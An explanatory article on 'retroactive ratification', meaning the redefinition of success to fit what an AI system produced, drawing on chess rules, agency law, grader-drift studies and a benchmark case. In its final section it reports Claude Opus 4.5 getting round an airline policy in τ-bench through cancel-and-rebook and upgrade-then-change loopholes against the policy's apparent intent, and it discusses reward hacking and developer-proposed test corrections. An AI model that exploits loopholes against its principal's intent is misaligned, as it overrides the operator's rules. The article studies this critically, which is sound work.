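# Retroactive ratification: redefining success to fit what an AI system did

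## What it means to accept an outcome after the fact

Retroactive ratification means accepting an unexpected result as a success by changing the definition of success after seeing the result. With AI systems, it happens when a program produces something its overseers did not ask for and they then change the test, the scoring guide or the stated goal so that the result passes. Sometimes the change repairs a badly written test, but at other times it means that the system has, in effect, set the goal. The phrase adapts a term from agency law, which covers people who act for others, and is not an established term in AI research.

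Suppose a firm asks an AI coding system to make its monthly sales report load in under two seconds, and writes an automated test that times the page. The test is the specification, meaning the written or coded statement of what counts as success. The firm's intent is what it wanted the test to capture, including unwritten requirements such as keeping the sales figures correct. The overseer, here the manager who ordered the work, is the person or body entitled to say what the system is for and whether it succeeded. The system gets the page to load in under two seconds by estimating the figures from a sample of the sales records. The test's writers didn't foresee this, so it is an unexpected output, a term that covers both good and bad surprises.

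The manager might now add a check that the figures are exact. That would be a specification correction, a change that brings the specification into line with an intent she held independently of the output. Or she might look at the estimates, decide they are good enough, and change the requirements to allow errors of up to two per cent. That is retroactive ratification, but it may also be a correction. If the sales staff only ever read the figures to the nearest thousand, the new wording describes what the firm wanted all along but had failed to say. It describes only what the system happened to produce if the accounts department needed exact figures and the manager did not want to reopen the matter.

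What an overseer's acceptance means depends largely on whether she could have refused. Objective-setting authority is the overseer's effective power to decide what counts as success, including the power to reject what the system produced. If a manager receives a new report the day before a board meeting and the old one no longer exists, she has very little of this authority left, even though she keeps her title.

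Specifications for AI systems take a few common forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, often an answer key, for comparing systems. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a human or a model uses to grade outputs with no single right answer, such as essays or medical advice. In training, the specification may be a reward, a number that the training procedure pushes the system to increase. Reward hacking is scoring well on any of these in a way that defeats the intent, as the sampled sales report does if the firm needed exact figures. An ingenious solution can earn the same score, so people need to know the intent to tell the two apart. But the intent can change, because graders' standards shift as they grade (criteria drift) and organisations come to treat a measure or a habit as the goal (goal displacement).

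### Strange means, fixed target

Accepting a surprising result is ratification only if the standard for success changes to fit it. In March 2016, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Professional commentators at first took the move for a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. Players revised their opinion of the move and some of their ideas about good play, but the target was still to win under the same scoring rule as before the match. If AlphaGo had lost and the organisers had awarded it the game for originality, they would have changed the target.

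This distinction is harder to maintain when people grade how a result was achieved. A Go teacher's rubric might take off points for moves like the one the machine played. If she removes that item after the match, she is changing a specification because of a machine's output. She has good grounds for doing so, because the rubric was a proxy for winning, and she can check who won without relying on her own taste or the machine's output. Essays, and many other things people now ask AI systems to do, have no comparable result to check.

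### The fifty-move rule

In chess, the written rule did change. A player may claim a draw once both sides have made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Hashemi (2023) writes in *The Saving 75-move rule*, a paper for the arbiters of the international chess federation FIDE, that the rule is meant to prevent endless play in a position that nobody can win. Fifty was a guess at how many such moves show that a position can't be won. Ruy López proposed it in 1561; Pietro Carrera later thought twenty-four was right, and La Bourdonnais argued for sixty. Players long believed that fifty moves were enough to win any winnable ending.

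They were wrong, and human analysts found this out before computers did. *Strategies for Constrained Optimisation* (Haworth, 2000) gives the fullest chronology. FIDE first allowed exceptions in 1974. It then granted 100 moves to two knights against a pawn in 1978, to one ending with blocked pawns in 1982 and to rook and bishop against rook in 1984. The two-knights exception rested on Troitzky's analysis from the early twentieth century, and the rook-and-bishop exception on Croskill's from 1864. In the 1980s, Ken Thompson's exhaustive computer searches of small endings found many more long wins. In 1988 FIDE replaced the 100-move clauses with an allowance of 75 moves for six endings. In 1991 Lewis Stiller found that rook and bishop can need 223 moves to make progress against two knights. FIDE, in Haworth's words, "gave up the chase" and in 1992 restored the fifty-move limit for all endings.

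Other histories differ on some of these dates. Hashemi says FIDE allowed extra moves as early as 1928 and dates the 75-move list to 1989. Golubenko (2026), in *A Game That Outlasted the Day (5)*, says the 1988 laws still allowed 100 moves, for eight endings. An earlier instalment, ChessBase's *A Game That Outlasted the Day (4)*, says the cut to 75 followed a 269-move game in February 1989. If FIDE made the decision in 1988 but did not print it in the laws until 1989, that would explain part of the disagreement. Haworth, Hashemi and Golubenko all say the 1984 laws included 100-move exceptions. The best-supported date for the return to fifty moves is 1992, because Haworth takes it from an account published the next year.

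The extensions were ratification in the sense defined above, because FIDE changed the rule after seeing results that the rule's writers had not foreseen. They were also corrections, because a draw claim that rescues a lost position defeats the rule's purpose, which was centuries older than the long wins. FIDE also kept control over which endings qualified and how many moves they got. Analysts had suggested a separate limit for each ending, but FIDE set a single limit for the six it listed. It left out bishop and knight against knight, which can take 77 moves according to Haworth's table. In a later forum post, *Endgames' EGTs causing rule changes* (2003), Haworth adds that FIDE rejected John Roycroft's case for allowing more moves in other endings.

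The withdrawal of 1992 is the more instructive of the two decisions. The long wins were real, and longer ones followed, up to 545 moves in 2013. But the fifty-move limit had always also served to make games end, which caused no conflict while everyone believed that fifty moves were enough to win. When that proved false, FIDE put keeping to schedule and sparing tired defenders ahead of allowing the theoretical wins. Hashemi notes that many of Thompson's wins ran through moves that looked random to people and hardly ever arose in play. Haworth thinks this was a poor choice when a player can demonstrably force the win, and writes that it "foreshortens the domain of chess itself". In correspondence chess, where games don't have to finish in a day, players may instead claim a win from computer tables that ignore the fifty-move limit when seven or fewer pieces remain.

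### Ratification in the law of agency

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) defines an agent as a person who agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. Instructions to agents are seldom complete, so the law gives agents implied authority to do what they reasonably understand the task to require, as *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains. Ratification applies to acts that neither express nor implied authority covers. AlphaGo's Move 37 was roughly a case of implied authority, since a program built to win needs no approval afterwards for where it places its stones.

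Section 4.01 of the Restatement defines ratification as affirming another's earlier act, so that the act takes effect as if done by an agent who had authority at the time. Section 4.03 restricts ratification to acts done, or purportedly done, on the principal's behalf, and section 4.04 requires the principal to have legal capacity. In *Ratification* (2009), DeMott, who was the Restatement's Reporter, traces the remaining conditions to two competing principles. The principal must really have consented, and the outsider who dealt with the agent must be treated fairly.

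Consent requires knowledge of the material facts (section 4.06). The American appeals judge Ikuta (2018), in *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc*, applied this rule to a marketing company whose contractor had sent unlawful text messages. The company had not ratified the messages, because it did not know that they broke the law and knew nothing that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. A principal can sometimes be bound despite not knowing a material fact. For example, a principal who knows that a chandelier came out of an old building, and approves its purchase without inspecting it, takes the risk that it needs expensive rewiring. Accepting a benefit does not by itself prove ratification. DeMott describes a client whose lawyer settled his injury claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the money. The client recovered the sum from a fund for victims of dishonest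 lawyers, and the insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by doing so. The court would not infer ratification from the payment alone.

DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option, because the principal can watch the market while the outsider waits and adopt the deal only if it has turned out well. Section 4.05 therefore makes ratification ineffective once changed circumstances would make it unfair to third parties, for instance after the outsider has announced a withdrawal. Section 4.07 bars the principal from ratifying only the favorable part of a transaction. A principal who ratifies a contract is also responsible for any misstatements the agent made to obtain it.

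Under section 4.02, a principal who ratifies only to avoid a loss does not thereby release the agent. If an agent lends out the principal's money without permission and the borrower goes bankrupt, the principal may claim in the bankruptcy and still pursue the agent. Repeated acceptance can also bind the principal to later acts. *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs* (Kleinberger, 2011) gives the example of a caretaker who repeatedly orders roof repairs that he may have no authority to order. The owner pays each invoice without comment. When the owner finally refuses to pay, the roofer can still collect, because the earlier payments made the caretaker look authorised.

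### Where the analogy with AI fails

An AI system is not an agent in law, because agency requires the agent's own consent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents fall outside the common-law category, though it still uses agency law to analyse them. A human agent who wants the principal's consent to an act of disloyalty must disclose every material fact, and one who oversteps may have to pay for the damage. An AI system has no assets and owes no legal duty of candour, so the overseer has to find the facts, and if the overseer refuses the work, the overseer or whoever relied on it bears the loss.

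Legal ratification also applies to a single act and doesn't change the agent's instructions. A changed specification governs every later output and, if it is used in training, shapes the next system too. Kleinberger's apartment owner is a closer parallel to this than the buyer of the chandelier. Much of the doctrine protects outsiders to the contract, who often have no counterpart with AI, though rival systems scored under the old wording come close. The most fundamental difference is that the doctrine presupposes that the principal's wishes come from somewhere other than the agent. An overseer who has spent weeks reading a system's outputs may want what she wants because of them. Researchers have tried to define such influence formally.

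### Five questions to ask of a case

The comparison still yields five questions. The second is adapted from the definition of ratification, and the other four are adapted fairly directly from the legal conditions.

1. Did the overseer know what the system had done? A passing score is not knowledge of how the system passed. FIDE had published analyses to go on, although Haworth points out that the computer results of the 1980s came from a single source.

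2. Would the overseer have accepted it if asked beforehand? Ratification treats the act as authorised from the start, so it is fair to ask whether the overseer would have authorised it. Hindsight contaminates the answer. Purposes on record, earlier rulings and the judgement of people who have not seen the output are better evidence than the overseer's memory.

3. Could the overseer have refused at bearable cost? DeMott describes ratification as an "uncoerced expression of will", and section 4.02 treats acceptance under threat of loss differently from free acceptance. FIDE could refuse, and in 1992 it did.

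4. Who proposed the change? In law the choice to ratify is the principal's alone. A proposal from the system, or from a developer whose score would rise, may still be right, but it needs a check by someone with nothing to gain.

5. Was it declared and applied to every system? Here the standard is higher than American law sets, since a ratification there can be valid though the principal tells nobody; German law requires the principal to tell the agent or the outsider. If an examiner changes an answer key for one model and leaves the others with their old marks, the scores no longer compare anything.

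Few cases depend on all five questions, and the answers can support different conclusions. For example, an overseer may announce a change openly and apply it to everyone, but never have had the power to refuse it.

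## How a grader's standard shifts while grading

Criteria drift, the shift in a grader's standards as she grades, can produce retroactive ratification without anyone deciding to redefine success. The grader may believe that she has only made the original definition clearer.

### Nine practitioners and a hundred tweets

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues coined the term in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), after testing EvalGen, a tool they built to help developers check the outputs of language models. EvalGen uses a language model to propose criteria in plain English, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. It then generates several candidate checks for each criterion, which are short programs or instructions to a grading model. Meanwhile, the developer marks a sample of outputs good or bad, and for each criterion EvalGen keeps the check that agrees best with those marks.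 This works well only if the developer marks by a settled standard.

Nine practitioners who had built products on language models took part in the study, and each had up to forty minutes with the tool. The outputs came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model. It was prompted to extract up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets, describe each entity in a sentence, choose only entities found in a source like Wikipedia, and not extract hashtags. Two participants graded some outputs before choosing criteria, and the other seven started with the criteria.

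Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output. They also reinterpreted their existing criteria to better fit the model's behaviour. For example, two of them had a criterion that the extracted entities should be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output containing an entity that was not one. After seeing that the number of proper nouns varied between outputs, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

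Shankar and colleagues do not call this retroactive ratification, but it fits the definition, since outputs that had failed would now pass. It is less clear whether it was also a correction. The prompt never mentioned proper nouns, and many common nouns have Wikipedia articles, so the two graders may have decided that their criterion was too strict. In that case they should have dropped it. If common nouns really were mistakes, they should have kept "all". Neither reading of the task supports "most", though it does fit what GPT-3.5-Turbo happened to produce. The best defence of "most" is that EvalGen offered only a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and a grader might reasonably not want to reject a whole output for one mistake in three.

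Another episode, in which the instruction about hashtags turned out to be ambiguous, looks more like learning. One participant wanted the model to ignore "#Nike", while another wanted it to list Nike without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, which searched for the hash character and so matched only the second participant's grades. The prompt had left the question open and the outputs exposed it, so neither reading was a concession to the model. A third participant, also unsure about hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

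Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria. They think some criteria depend on the particular outputs a person has seen, so a new model or a reworded prompt can make the criteria drift again. They compare this to courts, where standards keep developing as new cases arrive. A single short session with nine developers isn't enough to establish this. The researchers also supplied the task, because the participants' own data might have been confidential. None of the participants needed the tweets, and a developer with customers waiting might have kept "all" as the standard, or relaxed it sooner.

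### Criteria written before and after

To tell how outputs affected a grader's standard, we need a record of the standard from before the grader saw them. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) collected such records in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* from five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had sought help with diet or mathematics. Each participant read three prompts, such as a request for dietary advice from someone with Crohn's disease, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three model-written answers to each prompt and revised or added criteria. Five language models did the same exercise.

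Many of the criteria the dietitians wrote after reading the answers dealt with faults. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer had recommended them. Other criteria described what the answers already did. After one answer opened by calling a product a poor choice, a dietitian required the verdict to come first. Before reading any answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand, but afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2. The language models mostly based their criteria on features of the answers and added none for what was missing.

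Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is drift or overfitting, which in machine learning means fitting a set of examples so closely that the result fails on new ones. They can't tell from their study, because everyone working on a prompt read the same three answers. Dietitians who agree that the verdict should come first may have recognised good practice or may just have read the same good example. The researchers also did not test whether the later criteria led to more reliable grades.

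In *EvalAssist* (2025), Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues studied fifteen practitioners at one company who wrote criteria for an AI judge, a language model that grades other models' outputs. In the tool they used, participants could enter the verdict they expected for each output, then see the judge's verdict, an explanation and whether the two verdicts agreed. Some participants changed their expected verdicts partway through to match the judge's, often because the explanation had convinced them. One wrote that the judge "was more accurate than me on my own faithfulness metric". That may well be true, since the task was to check answers against a company document, which the participant could consult. But agreement can rise because either the participant's or the judge's verdicts changed, and a high final agreement rate does not show which.

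Participants also tended to narrow their criteria to fit the article in front of them, to the point that the criteria didn't work for summaries of other articles. This moved the standard closer to the sample, whether or not it became more lenient.

### The same idea, rated twice

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) tried to measure drift directly. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas on each of two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Six of the ideas came from an AI system. The seventh, a control, was a human-written idea based on a recent paper in the participant's field, and it appeared both times without warning. Participants scored every idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall mark from 0 to 10, for a total of 7,938 ratings.

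The control's average overall mark rose by 0.44 points (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01), which could easily be due to chance. Individual marks were much less steady than the average. By the study's calculation, one person's mark would have to move by about 4.4 points to be confidently called a real change of view. The weight participants gave each quality did not change detectably.

Between the two occasions, the researchers tuned an AI evaluator to the first set of ratings and used it to pick the second set of AI ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, which a developer would normally report as progress. Subtracting each participant's change on the control turned the gain into a loss of 0.156. The study's conclusion that the improvement did not last is stronger than its data allow, because the corrected interval, from −0.766 to 0.454, includes gains larger than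 the uncorrected one. The study does show that ratings of the same idea are unsteady, and that a gain of this size can't be distinguished from changes in how the raters score.

It also can't detect the kind of drift that Shankar and colleagues saw, because Zhang and colleagues fixed the eight qualities, so no participant could add a criterion or turn "all" into "most". Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) report in *Plausibility as Failure* that people rating chatbots over three rounds came to rely more on fluency and neat structure. But they changed both the tasks and the scoring forms between rounds, and either change could explain the result.

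### Reasons and memories after the fact

A grader who has changed a criterion can usually explain why, but experiments on choice blindness give reason to be cautious about such explanations. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice, but on some trials used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed only about a quarter of these swaps, even on a generous count, and many gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed something odd and were merely reluctant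 to say so.

*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) found the same effect with jam and tea. People noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

The results show that people can give sincere and fluent reasons for a choice they never made, so a justification offered afterwards is weak evidence of an earlier intent. They don't show that graders' standards shift, because the experimenters deceived their participants, whereas a grader who rewrites a rubric knows she is doing so.

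Memory has a similar weakness. In 1975 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to recall their predictions about President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When people believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it higher odds than they had. This hindsight bias is one reason to trust written records over an overseer's memory.

Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found in 1988 that people thought better of a doctor's decision to operate when the patient lived than when the patient died, even though the odds beforehand were the same. By analogy, a manager whose AI system estimated the sales figures without permission may come to think estimating was a sound method because no one has complained yet.

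### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Unlike tweets and research ideas, mammograms have a correct answer that does not depend on the grader. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and score them on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging. Each image came with a score that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next forty were wrong.

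When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience scored about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists got 19.8% right, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the researchers had simulated the AI, so the percentages do not carry over to clinical practice. Because the comparison is between correct and wrong suggestions, some of the gap may reflect help from the correct ones.

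AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 pilot study in which ten readers worked through a set of mammography cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On cancers that the tool had missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. On healthy cases that the tool had wrongly flagged, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. So the readers were not simply copying the tool, and they seem to have relied on it most where it marked nothing.

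These studies concern anchoring on a suggestion, which is narrower than criteria drift. The radiologists kept the same scale throughout, but their reading of the image changed. But if a suggested score can sway an experienced specialist even when the answer can be checked, a grader without a checkable answer has less protection against being swayed.

### Learning or accommodation

On a benign reading, criteria drift happens because people find out what they want by looking at examples. Shankar and colleagues compare it to teaching, where instructors often update a marking scheme as they discover common errors. A mathematics teacher who sees a valid proof that her scheme did not list should give it full marks and add it to the scheme. Some organisation theorists go further and argue that people discover their goals by acting.

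But the teacher has advantages that a developer may lack. She can check the proof, she has a syllabus written before the exam, and her scripts come from many students who make different mistakes, whereas a developer often grades the outputs of a single model. Not all educators favour revising a rubric while grading. Szymanski and colleagues cite a long-standing recommendation to write the rubric before reading any student work.

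The mammography experiments separate learning from accommodation better than the others, because the true diagnosis shows whether readers moved toward the correct answer or away from it. Among the studies of criteria, the clearest case of learning is the dietitian who ruled out the paleo diet. She had the relevant professional knowledge before she saw the answer, and the answer that prompted her new criterion failed it. A stricter standard is weak evidence of learning on its own. Requiring the verdict to come first is stricter, for example, but it favours the model that had already put the verdict first.

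The proper-noun case in EvalGen remains undecided, because nobody recorded beforehand what the two participants wanted and no outside fact could show whether "most" was right. Zhang and colleagues can't separate the two either, since they measured a change in ratings but didn't find its cause. They say that simple familiarity with the control idea may have played a part.

Asking people why they changed a judgment helps only a little. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave their reasons for revising a reading after seeing an AI system's output. When they changed the score, they cited an overlooked finding about as often as greater trust in the AI. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. It is right to distinguish these two reasons, but the evidence is self-reported, and the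 choice-blindness experiments give reason to discount self-reports.

A better experiment, which none of these studies ran, would give two groups the same task and show each group the outputs of a different model. If both groups arrived at the same new criteria, they would probably have learned something about the task. If each group's criteria moved towards what its own model tended to do, the outputs would have shaped the standard.

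### Blinded grading and regrading

Different kinds of blinding guard against different grading errors. Hiding which system produced an output prevents favouritism towards that system, but the grader's criteria can still drift as she reads the outputs. Hiding an AI judge's verdict prevents anchoring on it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends that clinicians make their first pass without seeing the judge's score or one another's ratings. It also recommends that teams set pass thresholds in advance and keep the original ratings after resolving disagreements. Keeping the original ratings is particularly important for ratification, because without them nobody can later see what changed.

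To limit criteria drift, it matters most that whoever writes or approves the criteria has not seen the outputs. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria from the prompt alone, before reading any output. In the tweet study, a colleague who had not seen the outputs could have decided whether common nouns were acceptable.

People who write criteria before seeing any outputs will miss things. One EvalGen participant who started with the criteria thought the tool should make everyone look at twenty examples first. A workable compromise is to study a sample, finalize the criteria, and then grade fresh outputs, preferably including some from another system. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that a sealed set of test cases loses its independence once its results start to guide revisions, so the fresh outputs stay independent only for a while.

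Regrading means grading earlier outputs again after a criterion changes, as teachers do when they amend a marking scheme partway through a pile. Shankar and colleagues suggest it to make grades more accurate and consistent. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial systems that write up medical consultations, in which changing only the AI judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. If a team rewords its rubric halfway through and doesn't regrade the early outputs, the inconsistency will carry over to any model it trains on those grades.

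Regrading makes the standard uniform, but it can't show that the standard is right. If "most" was a mistake, applying it to all 100 tweets only makes the mistake consistent. Regrading is more informative when the grader keeps both sets of marks, because she can then see which outputs changed and in which direction. Relaxing "all" to "most" can only turn fails into passes, and someone who had not graded those outputs could review a list of them and judge whether they should pass.

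Rescoring fixed reference cases can show whether a grader's standard has moved when nobody has knowingly changed it. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose regularly rescoring cases that clinicians have already labelled, to catch changes in an AI judge. The repeated idea in Zhang and colleagues' study checks human graders in the same way, though one per person is too few to give a precise correction. They say several would have worked better, but they used only one because the survey already took 20 to 30 minutes and fatigue would have introduced other errors.

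## The airline test in which a model found a way round the policy

Benchmark designers try to avoid criteria drift by fixing the right answers before they test any model. That doesn't help when a model finds an answer they hadn't thought of. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4.5, had changed flights for simulated airline passengers when the answer key listed refusal as correct. The company praised the solution in its launch announcement. It also sent corrections to the test's developers, and the model scored much higher on the corrected test.

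### How the test works

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, published the test in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which describes two simulated businesses, a shop and an airline. The airline has a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and there are fifty airline tasks. In each task, one language model plays a customer, using a private script that describes who she is and what she wants. The model under test plays the service agent. It has a written policy to follow and thirteen software tools, six of which can change the database, for example by cancelling a reservation.

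When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the final state that the answer key specifies. The agent passes if the two are identical and its messages contained all the information the key requires. There is no partial credit. If the key expects a refusal, the original booking must be unchanged, so an agent that changes the flight fails whatever its reasons.

This scoring is fair only if each task has a single right outcome. To ensure this, Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, on draft tasks, read what it did, and reworded the customer's script until they were sure no ambiguity remained. They could then copy and edit the model's actions to make the answer key. This method reveals only the ambiguities that GPT-4 Turbo ran into. Models of that generation were poor at these tasks (GPT-4o solved about 35% of the airline ones), so a better model could be expected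 to find outcomes they had missed.

Yao and colleagues concede that passing may be "necessary but not sufficient" for good service, since an agent can reach the right final state while breaking a rule on the way, such as acting without the customer's confirmation. This accounts for bad outputs that pass, but calling a pass necessary assumes that the answer key includes every good answer, and Opus 4.5's solution put that assumption in doubt.

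By then Sierra had a newer version, τ²-bench. Barres, its lead author, dates the release to June 2025 and describes τ²-bench as a test in which both the customer and the agent can act on the world. Sierra added a set of telephone-support tasks and kept the airline tasks from the first version.

### Two routes to a changed flight

The airline's policy forbids changes to flights booked in basic economy, the cheapest class. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the technical report released with Opus 4.5, describes two ways the model got round the ban.

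On the first route, the model cancelled the booking and made a new one for the dates the customer wanted, reasoning that this was not a "modification". Sometimes this is the intended solution. Yao and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with a customer who has a basic economy ticket to Los Angeles and wants to fly to San Francisco instead. The customer writes 21 hours after booking, and the policy allows cancellation within 24 hours, so the agent explains that it can't change the ticket and offers to cancel it and book another. Cancelling an older booking would break the written rule unless another exception applied. The system card does not give the age of the bookings that Opus 4.5 cancelled, so we can't tell how many of these cases involved a loophole.

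The second route is harder to judge. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic's launch announcement, prints the model's reasoning about a customer who wanted to fly two days later. The model noted that it could not change a basic economy flight, but then found the sentence "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights". It planned to upgrade the customer to economy or business, charge the customer the difference, and then move the flights, which the policy allows for every class above basic economy. The system card adds an optional last step, moving the customer back down to the cheaper cabin.

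Whether the workaround complied with the policy depends largely on the words "without changing the flights". Read strictly, they let a basic economy customer change cabin only if the flights stay the same. Opus 4.5 took them to describe only the upgrade itself, after which the customer holds an economy ticket like any other. The wording is unclear about whether the condition still applies once the upgrade is complete.

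Anthropic reports that several versions of the model saved during training did this without being told to, and attributes the behaviour to apparent sympathy for customers in trouble. The model's reasoning included the words "This is heartbreaking" when one simulated customer had to move a flight after a death in the family.

The upgrade route lowered Opus 4.5's score, so it was not reward hacking of the benchmark. The model followed the wording of the policy, which it could read, but failed against the answer key, which it couldn't. If the policy was meant to rule out every way of changing a basic economy flight, the model defeated that intent and the failing mark was correct. Otherwise the mark was a false fail, meaning a good output marked wrong.

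### Anthropic's three accounts

The launch announcement calls the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)". Anthropic writes that the benchmark "technically scored this as a failure" because nobody had anticipated this way of helping the customer. It says testers and customers had praised just this kind of creative problem solving, but adds that in other contexts, finding clever paths around intended constraints could count as reward hacking.

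The system card is much less favourable. It says the behaviour conflicted with the "apparent intent" of the policies, and describes the upgrade route as a way to reach "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent". It credits the model with being helpful, but also notes a gap between following the letter of an instruction and following its spirit. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on the two documents, remarks that the card does not give Anthropic's own opinion of the behaviour. The card indeed does not call the behaviour right or wrong, but it also gives no indication that the company was about to advertise the same episode.

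Anthropic returned to the case in January 2026 in its engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. It wrote that the model "failed" the test as written but had found "a better solution for the user".

These accounts can all be accurate, because they measure success by different people's interests. The customer did get a better result, but a service agent works for the airline, and a happier customer does not show that the airline would have agreed. The guide's general standard is more useful than its verdict on this case. It says a good task is one on which two experts would independently reach the same pass or fail verdict. Anthropic's announcement and its system card come close to giving different verdicts on this one.

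The system card reports an experiment in which Anthropic told the model explicitly that the policy was meant to prevent any path to a modification, not just direct modification. The model then stopped using the loopholes. An airline that disliked the upgrade route could therefore have closed it by giving the same instruction. This is good evidence that the overseer kept the power to refuse, at least with this model and in this setting. The experiment can't show what the people who wrote the policy had wanted before they saw the upgrade route.

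### What the corrections did to the scores

Anthropic made its own version of the airline tasks that corrected several faults in their set-up and grading, and submitted the fixes to Sierra. It published results for three of its models on both the original and corrected versions.

| Model | Original | Corrected | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | 17.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% | 7.4 points |
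| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% | 14.9 points |

Opus 4.5 led Sonnet 4.5 by 0.1 points on the original tasks and by 10.4 points on the corrected ones. A footnote elsewhere in the card gives a different original score for Opus 4.5, 67.9%, without explaining the discrepancy. By that score, Opus 4.5 started 2.1 points behind Sonnet 4.5 and gained 19.9 points on the corrected tasks.

These numbers don't establish that the loophole caused the extra gain. Anthropic says the fixes included "but [were] not limited to" the handling of loopholes, and it does not report them separately. If we treat Sonnet 4.5's gain as the effect of the other fixes, the loophole accounts for 10.3 points of Opus 4.5's gain. If we use Opus 4.1's gain instead, it accounts for 2.8. Neither calculation is sound, since the older models may have used the loophole too and may have failed on different faulty tasks. With fifty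 tasks, each one counts for two points, so Opus 4.5's entire gain is about nine tasks.

The scores don't show how Anthropic dealt with the loophole. It could have changed the answer key so that the upgrade route passed, or left the key alone and reworded the policy to forbid the route. Either change would raise Opus 4.5's score, the second because the model refuses when the wording is clearer, as the old key required. Only the first would be retroactive ratification, a term that none of these companies uses.

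A developer that proposes changes to a test of its own model has an interest in the result, but it also has the transcripts and is often the first to find mistakes in the test. Anthropic handled some of this well. It published the old scores beside the new ones and sent its fixes to the test's owner. It advised against using the airline section to compare models or to measure how well they follow policy, and it left the section out of the main table comparing Opus 4.5 with Google's and OpenAI's models.

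Anthropic gave corrected scores only for its own models, used one of them (Opus 4.1) to play the customer, and gave its models extra instructions aimed at their known weaknesses. The system card also doesn't describe how the company chose which tasks to examine. If it examined only failures, any false passes would have remained in the scores. For BrowseComp-Plus, a web research benchmark in the same system card, Anthropic rewrote the grading instructions and also regraded the existing transcripts of OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5's score rose from 70.12% to 72.89%, level with the best score for Opus 4.5. Doing the same for the airline tasks would have shown whether rivals' scores rose as much as those of Anthropic's models.

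### The wider revision

Researchers at Amazon also audited the airline tasks for *SABER*, a paper mainly about a safeguard that makes agents confirm irreversible actions (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025). They concluded that the benchmark's faults held airline scores to roughly 70%, and that Sierra had not repaired them in τ²-bench. In 31 of the 50 tasks, the customer's script was too vague. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" while having two on file, only one of which the answer key accepted. Some answer keys were wrong. One required the agent to send $150 in compensation for a delay to a customer who was not entitled to it.

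A ceiling near 70% could innocently explain Anthropic's figures. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 both scored almost exactly that on the original tasks, so the test may have been unable to show a difference between them. Amazon's results also show that correcting the tasks can raise some models' scores much more than others'. Without the safeguard, Claude Sonnet 4 went from 51.3% on the original tasks to 72.1% on the repaired ones, Alibaba's Qwen3 from 49.3% to 58.5%, and GPT-5 from 45.3% to 78.9%, which moved it from last of the three to first. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so it was not a disinterested auditor, but the biggest gain went to a model from one of Anthropic's competitors.

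The audit by Cuadron and colleagues is also directly relevant to the loophole, because it lists 24 corrected airline tasks and restates the policy rule that governs each. For a customer who wants to swap a one-stop flight for a nonstop one, they give the rule as "upgrade to economy before changing". They criticised the original answer key for allowing only one order of steps, but did not object to the upgrade. In another task they accept cancelling and rebooking when the agent can't modify a basic economy ticket, though elsewhere they insist that the agent first check that the customer is eligible to cancel.

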